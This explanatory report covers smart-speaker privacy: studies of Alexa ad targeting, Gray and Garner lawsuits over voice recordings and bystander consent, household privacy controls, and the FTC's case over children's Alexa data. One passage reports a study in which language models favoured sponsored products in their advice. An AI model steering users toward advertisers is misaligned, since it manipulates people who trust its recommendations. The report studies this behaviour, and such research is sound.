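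He may not have had to go to jail. Taiwanese courts can let people pay a fine instead of serving a sentence of six months or less. At the lowest rate, NT$1,000 a day, the fine for 150 days would be about US$4,700.

Fradella and colleagues, who teach forensics, consider both rulings defensible. They see the case as a sign that home devices now generate evidence continuously while the law remains a patchwork. The case is a better example of the patchwork than of continuous evidence, because the husband opened the vacuum's camera and pressed record himself, as he could have done with a baby monitor. A vacuum does record a map and a cleaning log on every run, and police could use them to check whether someone had moved the furniture or when the robot was running.

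The husband needed only the app on his phone, not a warrant or a hacker. The person who registered an Echo likewise needs only an app to play back saved requests from everyone in the house. In a divorce, this access may matter more than anything the police can obtain.

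## Are voice recordings used for advertising?

Amazon, Google and Apple probably don't use the sound of people's voices to choose advertisements, and nobody has published good evidence that they do. But Amazon does use records of what people buy and play through Alexa, and Google may use the text of requests to its older assistant. Since November 2025, Amazon has also sold ads that appear in Alexa+'s answers.

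The answer depends on whether a company uses the recording of a request, the transcript or the activity log. If someone with a cold asks an Echo to order paper towels, the recording captures their accent and congestion, while the log shows only an order, much as it would for one placed on Amazon's website. A company can truthfully promise to keep "voice recordings" out of advertising and still use the transcript or the log.

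The sound matters because software may learn things from it that the speaker never said. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tests whether AI models that accept audio can work out eight traits from a voice alone, including age, income, weight and health. Most of the clips come from public lectures, and the researchers also check whether a model is guessing the most common answer. The benchmark does not examine what smart-speaker companies do with recordings.

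### Ten Echo speakers and an advertising auction

Outsiders can't see how Amazon uses data on its servers, so researchers run persona experiments, in which they use new accounts in different ways and compare how the company treats them. For *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2023), Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues set up ten Echos, each with its own Amazon account, browser profile and internet address. They assigned nine of the Echos an interest, such as fashion, dating or pets, then installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in a matching category on each and played the skills' sample commands in a synthetic voice. The tenth Echo, the control, got no skills.

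A small computer acting as the router logged which servers each Echo contacted, but encryption hid the data the Echo sent. Of the 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon and 31 contacted outside companies, some of which specialise in audio advertising.

The researchers then used a browser logged in to each Amazon account to visit 200 websites, and recorded what advertisers bid to show ads. They could see the bids because many websites run part of the ad auction in the visitor's browser. Advertisers tend to bid more for people they know something about. If the fashion account drew higher bids than the control, information about its use of Alexa had probably influenced the auction.

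Installing the skills made no clear difference to the bids. After the researchers had talked to the skills, the median bid was higher on all nine interest accounts than on the control. The researchers measured each difference with a score, *r*, that runs from −1 to 1. It converts into the chance that a randomly chosen bid on the interest account beats a randomly chosen bid on the control, counting ties as half:

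chance = (1 + *r*) / 2

The table shows five of the nine accounts. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if Alexa use had no effect. The researchers raised the *p*-values to account for the nine comparisons and treated results under 0.05 as significant.

| Account | Median bid compared with the control | Chance of beating a control bid | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
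| Pets & Animals | 5.2 times | 71% | 0.030 |
| Connected Car | 3.3 times | 68% | 0.026 |
| Fashion & Style | 3.0 times | 66% | 0.040 |
| Wine & Beverages | 2.2 times | 60% | 0.225 |
| Health & Fitness | 1.9 times | 57% | 0.225 |

Six of the nine differences were significant. The study's best-known figure, bids up to 30 times higher, compares the highest bids on the Health & Fitness account with the average bid on the control. The overall difference for that account was the smallest and was not significant. Occasional very high bids seem to be normal in these auctions, since the control's average was about five times its median. "Two to five times higher" is a better summary of the effect.

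Even that result comes from one account per interest, all compared with the same control. If the control attracted low bids for some unrelated reason, bids for all nine interest accounts would look high. Bids for the interest and control accounts did not clearly differ before the researchers talked to the skills, which makes this less likely, but repeating the experiment with several control accounts would have been more convincing.

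The researchers also asked Amazon for the data it held on each account. The data included profiling labels, which are traits or interests that a company attaches to a user's account, often to choose ads. Amazon labelled the fashion account as interested in fashion and beauty, and the smart-home account as interested in electronics and DIY. It also labelled the health account as interested in DIY, which is a poor match. Amazon returned no interests for the other six accounts. I think the labels are better evidence than the bids, because they came from Amazon and the accounts had done almost nothing except use Alexa.

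The ads themselves were less revealing. The researchers collected 20,210 ads and checked 334 by hand, and only a few of those seemed to match how the account had been used. One, for a dehumidifier, appeared seven times on the health account after the researchers had used an air-quality skill.

### The 41 advertisers

The same experiment found that 41 advertising companies synced cookies with Amazon. A cookie is a small file that stores a number an advertising company uses to recognise a browser. Two companies with different numbers for the same browser can't combine their records until one gives its number to the other, which is called cookie syncing.

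The 41 companies sent their numbers to Amazon, but Amazon sent none back. This syncing happened while the researchers were browsing the web, not in the Echos' own traffic, and they found the same behaviour in web data that others had collected earlier. The finding shows that Amazon could recognise the same browser across many advertisers' systems, which would help it use any of its data, including Alexa's, for ads on other websites. It doesn't show that the 41 companies received data from Alexa.

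Companies that synced with Amazon made higher average bids than other companies on six of the nine interest accounts. But they also bid three times as much as the others on the control account, which had no skill activity for Amazon to share, so they may just pay more for ads.

### Questions and commands

Talking to a skill produces a recording, a transcript and a log entry at once, so the Echo experiment couldn't show which of them Amazon had used. *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues, 2024) came closer. It tested Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri without skills, in 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries over 20 months. The experiment count includes every check of an account for labels and every opt-out, and the main results rest on ten accounts for each trait or interest.

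Each account was new and had its own phone number. The researchers played recorded queries to the assistant, such as questions a married person or a renter might ask, and then looked up the labels on the account. Because all the recordings used one author's voice, any difference between accounts on the same assistant came from what the voice said. The experiment therefore could not detect profiling based on how a voice sounds.

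In the Alexa tests, general questions about a subject produced no advertising labels. Commands, such as adding a product to a shopping list, produced the right label on every account after an average of 7.7 days, and doing the same things on Amazon's website gave nearly the same result. This is the best evidence that Amazon built its advertising labels from the log in 2024. If it had been searching transcripts for subjects of interest, a series of questions about fashion should have been enough to produce a label.

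Google's labels were much less accurate. The researchers created 200 accounts and left them unused for a week. Google labelled 195 of them as homeowners without children and 194 as having a moderately high income. These were evidently default guesses. The researchers suggest Google may have based them on location, estimated from the internet address.

After the queries, Google recognised eight of the ten renters and seven of the ten married people, but only one of the ten people in a relationship. It kept labelling the accounts that asked a parent's questions as childless. Labels took 18 days on average to appear, compared with about two days when the researchers typed the same queries into Google's website. Across the seven labels that either method produced, speech led to the right one 34% of the time and typing 63%. (The paper gives 48% for speech, but that leaves out two labels that speech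 never produced.)

Google's labeling also became slower and less accurate. Accuracy on four labels fell from 80% in spring 2023 to about 25% by summer 2024. Google may have been giving less weight to speech, but the researchers couldn't see why the results changed.

They found no profiling labels from Siri on any account, including their own. They also linked Google accounts to the iPhone they used for Siri, in case Google was building profiles from searches that Siri passed on. They saw no change in four weeks.

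These findings depend on companies disclosing the labels they hold. The study can show that Google and Amazon label people, but when a label is missing, the company may not have one or may not have disclosed it. The accounts also shared one internet address and some devices, so one test may have affected another.

Opting out worked in both cases where the researchers could test it. When they turned Google's personalised ads off for a week and then back on, the labels were gone and did not return within four weeks. Amazon showed generic ads after an opt-out. Google lets people correct a single label, but Amazon users could remove a wrong one only by opting out completely.

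### Amazon's answer and *Gray v. Amazon*

The Echo experiment first appeared in April 2022 in *Your Echoes are Heard*, an early version of the paper. The researchers wrote that Amazon "processes voice data" to infer people's interests. Amazon told The Verge that many of their conclusions came from "inaccurate inferences or speculation", according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo voice data used for ad targeting, researchers say*. Amazon also said it did not sell customers' personal information or share Alexa requests with advertising networks.

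But Amazon also confirmed part of the finding, saying that if someone asks Alexa to order paper towels or play a song, the record of that purchase or song may influence the ads they see on Amazon and elsewhere (MediaPost, *Amazon Prevails In Privacy Battle Over Alexa Ad Targeting*). Amazon's two statements are compatible, because Amazon can show someone an ad for a brand without telling the brand what that person asked Alexa. The 2023 version of the paper uses the term "interaction data" instead of "voice data", which fits the evidence better.

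Two Echo owners, James Gray of Ohio and Scott Horton of Massachusetts, sued Amazon in June 2022. Amazon spokespeople had told reporters three times between 2017 and 2019 that the company did not use voice recordings for targeted advertising, and the owners argued that the research showed that it did. Judge Barbara Rothstein of the Western District of Washington dismissed the case, *Gray v. Amazon.com* (2023), in January 2023.

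She concluded that even if Amazon did use what people said to Alexa for advertising, its policies had disclosed this and allowed it. Owners who accept the Alexa terms are also bound by Amazon's general Privacy Notice, which gives "voice recordings when you speak to Alexa" as an example of personal information. Elsewhere, the notice states that Amazon uses personal information for ads based on customers' interests.

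Judges at this stage assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so Rothstein didn't decide whether Amazon used the recordings for ads. Amazon denied it and said it used only transaction records. But under Rothstein's reading, Amazon's contract would let it use recordings for ads, so owners have less protection than the company's public statements suggest.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal in May 2024 (*Gray v. Amazon.com*). The judges agreed that the notice was clear enough. They rejected the consumer-protection claim partly because Gray and Horton had not alleged that they knew of Amazon's denials when they bought their speakers. Someone who had relied on those denials might have a stronger case, and the decision is not binding precedent. Gray and Horton asked for a new hearing, arguing that the ruling would encourage vague disclosures, but the court refused (MediaPost's *Court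 Turns Away Amazon Users In Battle Over Ad Targeting*).

Amazon said it had disclosed since at least 2016 that it might use Alexa interactions for ads, according to MediaPost's *Alexa Users Seek To Reinstate Privacy Claims Over Ad Targeting*. Iqbal and colleagues found no mention of this on Amazon's pages about Alexa and privacy, and Amazon added one after an early version of their paper came out. Both accounts could be true, because a general notice for all of Amazon's services can be enough for a court even if most Echo owners learn very little from it.

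### Ads inside the conversation

The researchers who tested the Echos studied ads on websites because the speakers carried so little advertising at the time. LLM-based assistants have changed that, and in 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that longer conversations with Alexa+ would create openings for advertising (EMARKETER's *Amazon eyes ads and subscriptions to monetize Alexa+*).

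Amazon now sells several kinds of ads on Alexa. If someone asks an Echo with a screen to show mirrorless cameras, the results can include a sponsored one, which they can tell Alexa to add to their basket. Companies that already run sponsored ads on Amazon are included automatically, according to Amazon's *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). The article describes a customer asking for the best lamp for a child's room as "a fundamentally engaging advertising moment". Requests for something to watch can bring up sponsored films and channels. Amazon launched this in the United States and opened it to self-service advertisers in June 2026.

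Amazon can choose an ad like the one for the camera from the words of the request alone, without a profile, as search engines do. It now uses the meaning of a request to choose an ad while the person is still talking, so its old example of paper towels no longer covers everything it does.

Other ads draw on a person's past use of Alexa. In June 2026, Amazon introduced ads that let people complete a purchase by talking to Alexa+. Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) describes a person who often asks Alexa for a musician's songs and then sees an ad for that musician's concert. In another example, someone starts an order from a Papa Johns ad, and Alexa suggests pepperoni because it remembers their favourite topping from earlier conversations. Alexa uses those conversations after the person has responded to the ad, and Amazon doesn't explain in the announcement whether they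 can also determine which ad appears.

A sponsored suggestion is harder to judge in a conversation than on a page of search results, because the assistant may present it as advice. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve language models and found that adding an instruction of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) that asked for a comparison table removed every model's preference for sponsored products, except harmful ones. This is encouraging for people who type, but the test didn't cover home assistants, and a comparison table is not much use on a speaker without a screen.

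Google's current policy is different. On its privacy page for home devices, Google says that it does not use interactions with Gemini for Home to show ads. If someone uses the assistant to reach another service, such as a music app, that service's own terms apply. The rules for the older Google Assistant are looser. Google doesn't use audio recordings, video or sensor readings to personalise ads, but it may use the text of a request, even one about the weather. Turning a Nest thermostat by hand doesn't affect the ads a person sees, but asking the Assistant to change the temperature might.

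A household's protection therefore depends on which assistant it has. Homes that switch to Gemini for Home cannot switch back, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, so more homes should come under the stricter rule over time, unless Google changes it. In a lawsuit over false wakes, which Google has since settled, the plaintiffs also alleged that it used the recordings for advertising.

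Apple said in January 2025 that it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles or made it available for advertising. The lack of labels in the persona experiment is consistent with that statement, although Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues think Apple's advertising policy could allow such profiling. Both the statement and the experiment predate Siri AI.

| Assistant | Sound used for ads? | Words used for ads? | Log used for ads? |
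|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ | Amazon has denied it | Yes, to match ads to requests | Yes |
| Google Assistant | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Gemini for Home | No | No | Only by other services, under their terms |
| Siri | No | No | No |

These are the companies' own accounts, and there seems to be no published persona experiment on any of the three LLM-based assistants. The nearest recent measurement is of assistants built into web browsers. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) found that at least one of them, Sider, gave answers that reflected a test user's age, wealth and interests. A browser assistant can read the pages someone visits, so this is weak evidence about a speaker. The 2024 finding that general questions to the old Alexa left no advertising labels is also out of date, because Amazon now sells ads alongside that kind of conversation.

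## Do the people in the home know about the recording and agree to it?

Only the person who registers the device agrees to its terms, usually by tapping through a screen, and many don't know what they agreed to. Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, found that just under half of 116 American owners knew that the company kept their recordings indefinitely. The others in the home see no terms, but a federal judge ruled in 2026 that some of them had agreed to the recording anyway.

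### What happens at set-up

Someone registering an Echo first sees a welcome screen, where Amazon explains that it processes and keeps Alexa audio and other data in the cloud to provide and improve its services. The screen links to the Alexa terms and the privacy notice, and the person must accept the terms to finish registering. The wording has stayed much the same since 2017, according to the March 2026 order in *Garner v. Amazon* by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington.

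Amazon puts other details in its FAQs, which users don't have to open. The judge found that since at least 2019 the FAQs have covered human review and what happens to recordings from false wakes.

A partner, lodger or babysitter sees none of this, because anyone can use Alexa without signing in. The account holder accepts Amazon's terms on behalf of "all other persons who use Alexa under your account".

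Other makers also leave this to the owner. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined the English-language privacy policies of major brands. Policies that mentioned bystanders usually did so in an obscure disclaimer that put the legal and ethical responsibility on the owner, with almost no advice on how to meet it. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found similar neglect in China across device types. So a person who buys a speaker may become responsible for telling the cleaner about it, probably without realizing it.

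### What owners know and do

Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, asked 17 American smart speaker users to keep a diary for a week in July 2017 and then interviewed them at home. They didn't mention privacy when recruiting, to avoid attracting people with strong views about it. None of the users recorded doing anything to protect their privacy. Six had noticed accidental activations and found them funny. One user had never connected smart speakers with privacy until the interview.

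Most of the users had some idea that they were giving up privacy for convenience. Eleven said they had made that trade or were willing to, often with resignation, because they felt Amazon or Google already knew so much about them. Two participants lived with a speaker that their spouse had set up, and neither knew it had a mute button. Two people are far too few to generalise from, but this is what one would expect if only one person in a couple reads the instructions.

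The researchers also interviewed 17 people who had considered a speaker and decided against it, eight of them for privacy reasons. Surveys of owners can miss people who object strongly, because those people can choose not to buy a speaker. They may still have to live with one if someone else in their home buys it.

In a survey by Malkin and colleagues, a browser extension fetched five random recordings from each owner's account and played them back to the owner. The researchers never received the audio. When asked what happened to a recording after Alexa or Google had answered, 48% of owners said the company kept it indefinitely, which was correct at the time. Another 41% thought the company kept it only temporarily, 4% thought it kept nothing, and the rest were unsure. More than half didn't know they could look up their past requests, and almost half of those who did know were unaware they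 could delete them.

More than a third of the recordings were of someone other than the owner, either another member of the household (32%) or a guest (4%). Amazon and Google therefore held many recordings of people who had probably never accepted their terms. The owners also judged that over 10% of the recordings were unintended. That is much more than the 1% in the *Garner* evidence, partly because the higher figure includes noise and cases where a friend was named Alexa.

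About 72% of owners had never had a privacy concern about the speaker, and many thought that anyone listening would be bored. But they would not have chosen the default for storage. They found it acceptable to store 91% of the recordings for a week, but unacceptable to store 47% permanently. Nearly two-thirds wanted the company to delete recordings after a fixed time, and their median choice was 28 days. The shortest time limit that Amazon offers today is three months.

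The participants were online workers willing to install a browser extension, so they probably knew more than the average owner. But the survey took place in February 2019, two months before the first big news story about human reviewers, and owners may have learned something since. People also sometimes overestimate how long a device keeps their data. *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory study in which 58% of participants thought that a device stored their data forever, when it discarded the data after a while.

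Saudi users seem much more active in protecting their privacy. In *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), Alorini, Wu and colleagues had 16 people in Saudi Arabia, 13 of them men, spend a week keeping diaries, mapping their homes and responding to imagined scenarios, and interviewed them in August and September 2024. Participants muted the speaker, unplugged it, or avoided sensitive subjects near it. One household had agreed to turn the assistant off for private conversations. Several participants kept the speaker in a bedroom so that fewer people could reach it, although others thought a bedroom was the worst place for a microphone.

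The researchers link some of the difference to Saudi norms about family and modesty. But their participants spent a week writing about privacy before the interviews, while Lau and colleagues did not raise the subject until late in theirs. Seven years of news stories also separate the two studies. The Saudi results are good evidence of what people do once they are thinking about the microphone, but weaker evidence of how often they think about it.

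Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy across the boundary*, surveyed 412 Chinese users of home assistants and interviewed 40 of them. Users rated the risk much higher once data left the home network, and their ratings jumped again once the provider passed it to a third party. Promises to anonymise the data did little to reassure them about third parties, because they doubted that anyone would keep those promises. Alexa+ sends data both out of the home and on to a third party when it shares earlier conversations with a skill's developer. But the ratings measure worry rather than knowledge, and there seems to be no published test of whether people who use Alexa+ or Gemini for Home know what it remembers about them or their guests.

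### One conversation in a kitchen

Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that privacy means that information flows in the ways people expect in a given setting. Patients expect their doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to their employer. The theory describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the conditions under which the information passes, such as confidentiality). Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

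Suppose Maria is visiting her sister Dana and says in the kitchen that a cancer scare has taught her a lesson. The Echo on the counter, which Dana's husband Tom registered, mistakes "a lesson" for "Alexa" and records the next few seconds.

| | What Maria expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Maria | The Echo |
| Recipient | Dana | Amazon, perhaps a reviewer, and Tom if he checks the app |
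| Subject | Maria | Maria |
| Information | Her health | Her health and the sound of her voice |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, with no record | Automatic, and stored until Tom deletes it |

Four of the five parameters have changed, so Maria has grounds to complain even if nobody ever plays the recording. Tom accepted Amazon's terms, but that doesn't resolve her complaint, because the information was never his.

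Suppose Dana says, "Alexa, remind me to drive Maria to the hospital on Thursday." Dana chose to use the assistant, and the Echo worked as intended, but the request is about Maria, who may not want Amazon to know about the trip. Most discussion of consent is about the person speaking. When an assistant remembers facts about people, as in Amazon's demonstration with the two dinner guests, the consent of the person spoken about matters just as much.

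Malkin and colleagues' results fit the theory well. Owners were comfortable with Amazon or Google using a request to answer it, and they found it acceptable for the company to use 74% of the recordings to improve the assistant. They objected when the purpose or recipient changed, and found it unacceptable to use 65% of the recordings for other companies' promotional offers.

The theory's weak point is that people's expectations adapt. If every kitchen had a speaker and every guest knew it, a recording of Maria might count as normal. Nissenbaum answers that a new practice must also serve the purposes of the setting, and a kitchen serves them less well if a sister can't confide there. That is a good reason to object to the recording, though it is harder to measure in a survey than expectations are.

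### Who agreed, according to the *Garner* rulings

Alexa users raised the same question in court in 2021, when they filed the *Garner* lawsuit. Judge Robert Lasnik's answers depended on who had registered the speaker and what the other people in the home knew.

The registrants lost. Lasnik had already dismissed their wiretap claims because they had accepted Amazon's terms. Their remaining claim was that Amazon had deceived them. He certified a class for it in 2025 but rejected the claim in March 2026. He found that Amazon had disclosed false wakes during registration. He was willing to assume that Amazon had, for some time, misled people about deletion and about keeping and using recordings from false wakes, but the registrants who sued couldn't show that this had harmed them. No reviewer had heard their false wakes, none of them claimed to have tried to delete a recording, and they offered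 no evidence that they had read the statements they called misleading.

Amazon benefited twice from few people reading the documents. It could rely on disclosures whether or not customers had read them, and customers couldn't complain about misleading passages they hadn't read. Both steps are ordinary consumer law. The first concerns what a typical customer could have learned, and the second what caused a particular customer's loss. But the result isn't evidence that registrants knew what they were agreeing to, and Malkin and colleagues' survey suggests that many did not. The users asked Lasnik in April to reinstate the claim, and Amazon opposed the request in May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

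Michael McNealy of New Hampshire lost his wiretap claim even though his wife had registered the device. Lasnik concluded that she had been his agent, so her acceptance counted as his. The couple had bought their first Alexa device together, she had his permission to act for him in anything to do with electronics, and she had set up particular features he asked for. Courthouse News' *Amazon wins partial dismissal in Alexa wiretapping class action* reports that all three people whose wiretap claims failed had registered devices themselves, which is wrong in McNealy's case.

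Lorlie Tesoriero of Washington State kept hers. Her husband had bought the speaker and set it up. Amazon pointed out that she had described herself as not technical and said she left such things to him. Lasnik thought this could mean she had authorised him to accept terms for her, or only that he had opened the box. He also refused to apply the clause about "all other persons", because using an appliance somebody else bought doesn't make a person a party to the contract.

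The two cases can be hard to tell apart. Many couples leave the technology to one partner, and a wife who asks her husband to add her favourite radio station is already somewhat like McNealy.

Lasnik then considered whether Tesoriero had consented by her behaviour. He decided that she had consented to the recording of deliberate commands, because Alexa can't work without recording them. False wakes were different, because people were talking to each other and not using any technology. Tesoriero had known about the wake word and had created a voice profile so that Alexa would understand her accent, but this didn't prove she knew that Alexa could record her conversations. Her 2021 lawsuit did prove that she knew, and she went on living with the speaker and using it, so Lasnik held that she had consented to any false wakes after she sued.

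Two other non-registrants, Ricky Babani of Florida and Caron Watkins of Maryland, kept their claims under their own states' laws. All three can also pursue federal claims over false wakes.

### Does staying in the home amount to consent?

Lasnik had sensible reasons for his conclusion. He followed *State v. Townsend*, a 2002 Washington Supreme Court decision that people consent to recording when they send messages they know will be recorded. Tesoriero could have muted the speaker or stopped talking to it. Without a rule like *Townsend*'s, a person could leave a speaker running and build a larger claim every month.

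But agreeing to a risk normally requires a reasonable way to refuse it. The man in *Townsend* could have sent his messages another way. Tesoriero could have persuaded her husband to get rid of the speaker, kept muting a device that he wanted on, or moved out. Her options are not comparable to his. The *Townsend* analogy is weakest for false wakes because, as Lasnik noted, the people in the room aren't using anything.

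The rule can also leave people worse off for knowing about false wakes. If two women live in identical homes and only one has read an article on the subject, she may have lost a right that the other still has. By publicising its mistakes, a company could weaken the claims of everyone who hadn't registered a device. People who did register can be held to the terms even if they never read them.

Under contextual integrity, knowing where information flows is different from finding that flow appropriate. Tesoriero sued because she found it inappropriate, so it seems wrong to treat her lawsuit as evidence that she agreed to it.

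Lasnik relied on Tesoriero both living near the speaker and using it, so his ruling doesn't settle whether a lodger who knows about the speaker but never talks to it consents to being recorded. He also applied Washington law, and he left it to a jury or other fact-finder to decide whether the remaining plaintiffs should have known about the recording before they sued.

Federal law leaves a different gap, because it generally allows recording if one party to a conversation has agreed beforehand. If a registrant's acceptance of the terms counted as agreement, it might cover every conversation the registrant takes part in. The March order doesn't settle this for false wakes.

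### Guests, domestic workers and partners

Owners can listen to other people's requests, and some do. One of Lau and colleagues' participants checked the recordings to see what house sitters had asked for, and called this "a little voyeuristic". In Malkin and colleagues' survey, 57% of the owners who had looked through their history had found recordings of someone else. Only four of them had discussed a recording with the person in it, who in three cases was a child. Other people may also be able to hear the owner's recordings. Although 72% of owners thought that nobody else in the household could, up to 28% of all owners may have been mistaken, since someone else had the app or a link to the account.

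Still, owners were more protective of other people than of themselves. Some chose to delete the recording of a harmless request only because a guest had made it. Malkin and colleagues therefore suggest asking people to choose privacy settings for others.

In the Saudi study, one man kept an Alexa speaker in his room without his family knowing. Another recalled a female visitor who was uncomfortable because a device with a camera was nearby.

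Domestic workers' comfort with a device depends a great deal on its purpose. Researchers who interviewed 25 nannies and 16 parents in the United States found that most of the nannies were comfortable with their employers' speakers and televisions, which had nothing to do with them. They were less comfortable with indoor cameras, because the parents were often using them to watch the nanny. A speaker with a camera, such as Amazon's Echo Show, makes that distinction less clear. A nanny also has more to lose by objecting than a dinner guest does. *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022), a review of earlier research, reports that smart homes tend to copy the power relations already in the household and give more control to whoever runs the devices. It also covers a study that surveyed 386 incidental users and recommended that owners talk to them more.

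Talking doesn't help when the person who runs the devices is abusive. A controlling partner who registered the speaker can play back requests and, if it has a camera, may be able to look into the room from a phone. The partner can also change the heating, lights or locks if they are connected. Lau and colleagues and Malkin and colleagues both cite 2018 news reports of abusers using home devices this way, but neither study measured how often it happens.

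Staying in the home is least convincing as a sign of consent when a woman is afraid of her partner. She may know exactly what the speaker records but not dare to object, and she may be unable to leave. If she unplugged the speaker, her partner would know she had noticed. The account controls don't help her either, because he holds the account. Better protection would have to work without the account holder's cooperation, for instance by giving each adult a private history that he can't open.

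### Which controls people use

The studies from the United States found very little use of the existing controls. The Saudi researchers didn't count how many people used each control.

| Control | Who can use it | Lau and colleagues (17 users, 2017) | Malkin and colleagues (116 owners, 2019) | Alorini and colleagues (16 users, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mute button | Anyone in the room | 2 | About 5% | Common |
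| Unplugging | Anyone in the room | None reported | About 4% | Common |
| Deleting recordings | Account holder | 1 | About 8% | About half checked recordings or settings |

The mute button is the most useful control for people who aren't registered on the device, because it requires no account. But it is inconvenient, because someone has to walk over to a device designed to be used without touching it. Eleven of Lau and colleagues' 17 users knew what the button did, and one of the two who pressed it did so mainly to stop a child from playing with the speaker. Another user thought it silenced Alexa's voice, like the mute button on a television remote. Several people in both the American and the Saudi interviews didn't trust the button and preferred to unplug the device.

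Engineers have tried to make it obvious whether a microphone is on. Alorini and colleagues describe Candid Mic, a wireless microphone with no battery. It draws its power from a person's deliberate action, so it can't record without one. This is a much stronger guarantee than an indicator light, but people can't use the microphone hands-free. Lau and colleagues mention an earlier test in which 12 people tried an assistant with a button and felt that pressing it took away the convenience. The Saudi participants were divided about a ring or necklace that would mute the speaker, and one man thought such jewellery suited women better.

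Dubois and colleagues found that the light on an Echo is a fairly reliable sign of recording, but a guest facing the other way won't see it. A sound at the start of each recording would reach everyone in the room, including people who don't know what a wake word is. At least one participant in Malkin and colleagues' study had turned on such a sound on a Google speaker. None of these studies measured whether visitors notice or understand either signal.

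Better menus would help the account holder. *Convenience vs. Control* (2026), a focus-group study of young people, found that participants who felt able to manage their privacy on a phone did not feel able to on a speaker. Alorini and colleagues cite a prototype called PriviFy, a box with knobs, buttons and lights for privacy settings, which scored 82.8 out of 100 for usability, well above the Alexa app. People found it easy to use in a test, but the score doesn't show whether they would still be using it six months later.

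People's stated intentions are a poor guide to whether they will delete their recordings. In Malkin and colleagues' survey, 78% said they would probably use automatic deletion if the company offered it, but only 8% had ever deleted anything by hand. Automatic deletion takes less effort, so some of that gap may reflect real demand, but relying on people to find the setting would be risky. Even the people suing Amazon hadn't claimed to have tried deleting their recordings.

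Khatun and colleagues tested a more technical remedy, showing people where their devices send data. They gave 35 people a report on the network traffic in their own homes and showed 132 others a simulated one. People whose expectations matched the report were more satisfied and more inclined to keep using the device. Participants could also mark connections they wanted to block. But the first group had signed up for a network-monitoring tool, which most households will never do, and marking a connection only shows a willingness to block it. Blocking an advertising server may be harmless, but blocking Amazon's own servers would stop Alexa from answering most requests.

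Guest modes could do more, because they can work without anyone in the home doing anything. Lau and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a speaker should switch to guest mode whenever it hears an unfamiliar voice, carrying out simple requests without keeping a record. In 2019, Google was still saving unrecognised voices to the account of the first person to set up Voice Match. With Gemini for Home, Google now keeps guests' transcripts only temporarily, which is close to what Lau and colleagues proposed. Amazon could adopt the same default for any voice it can't match.

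*Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* recommends that guests and domestic workers should be able to ask for the deletion of their own data. But to delete a cleaner's recordings, a company would have to find them among everyone else's, and the obvious way to do that is to make a voiceprint of the cleaner.

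## How are children affected?

Children can use a smart speaker before they can read or type, but they can't accept its terms, so in the United States a parent has to consent for anyone under 13. The best-documented problem is how children's recordings have been handled. In 2023 the federal government accused Amazon of keeping them indefinitely by default and of keeping transcripts that parents thought they had deleted. There is less evidence about behaviour. Young children often think Alexa has thoughts and feelings, and they can learn from a well-designed assistant, but most of the experiments consisted of a single short session. A newer concern is that some chatbot toys have given sexual answers to testers.

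### The case against Amazon

In May 2018 Amazon launched the Echo Dot Kids Edition, a speaker costing about $70, along with a free service that let parents control what their children did with Alexa. A parent set up a profile with the child's name, birth date and gender. More than 800,000 children under 13 had profiles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). The department sued on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA).

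Campaign groups including the Center for Digital Democracy had asked the FTC to investigate Amazon in 2019, according to EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids' Privacy Violations* (2023). In a video they made, a child asks Alexa to remember that she is allergic to walnuts, and an adult then tries to delete everything she told it. When the child asks again, Alexa's answer still includes the walnut allergy. The groups also found that about 85% of the more than 2,000 Alexa skills for children had no posted privacy policy, Courthouse News reported. Amazon said its speaker complied with the law.

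According to the government's complaint, Amazon also kept children's recordings and transcripts forever unless a parent stepped in, even if the child had stopped using Alexa years before. Until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a recording, Amazon removed the audio but kept the transcript elsewhere and went on using it to improve its products. The parent could no longer see the transcript, so the deletion seemed to have worked. For about a year, 30,000 employees had access to Alexa users' recordings, and roughly half of them had no business reason for it.

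Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings: to answer requests, to let parents review them, and to improve speech recognition. The government replied that answering a request takes a few seconds, and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping a recording forever. That seems right, though the third reason explains why Amazon wanted the recordings. Children speak differently from adults, so their recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand them. Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in the agency's announcement that companies can't keep children's data forever, and "certainly not to train their algorithms". *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (Bedoya, 2023), a separate opinion that two other commissioners joined, addresses Amazon's justification.

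Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty to settle the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. That is about $31 for each child profile, or about 35 minutes of the company's revenue at the $380 billion a year given in the complaint. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) also requires Amazon to find child profiles unused for 18 months and delete their data within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it. Amazon must carry out deletion requests and may not mislead people about them.

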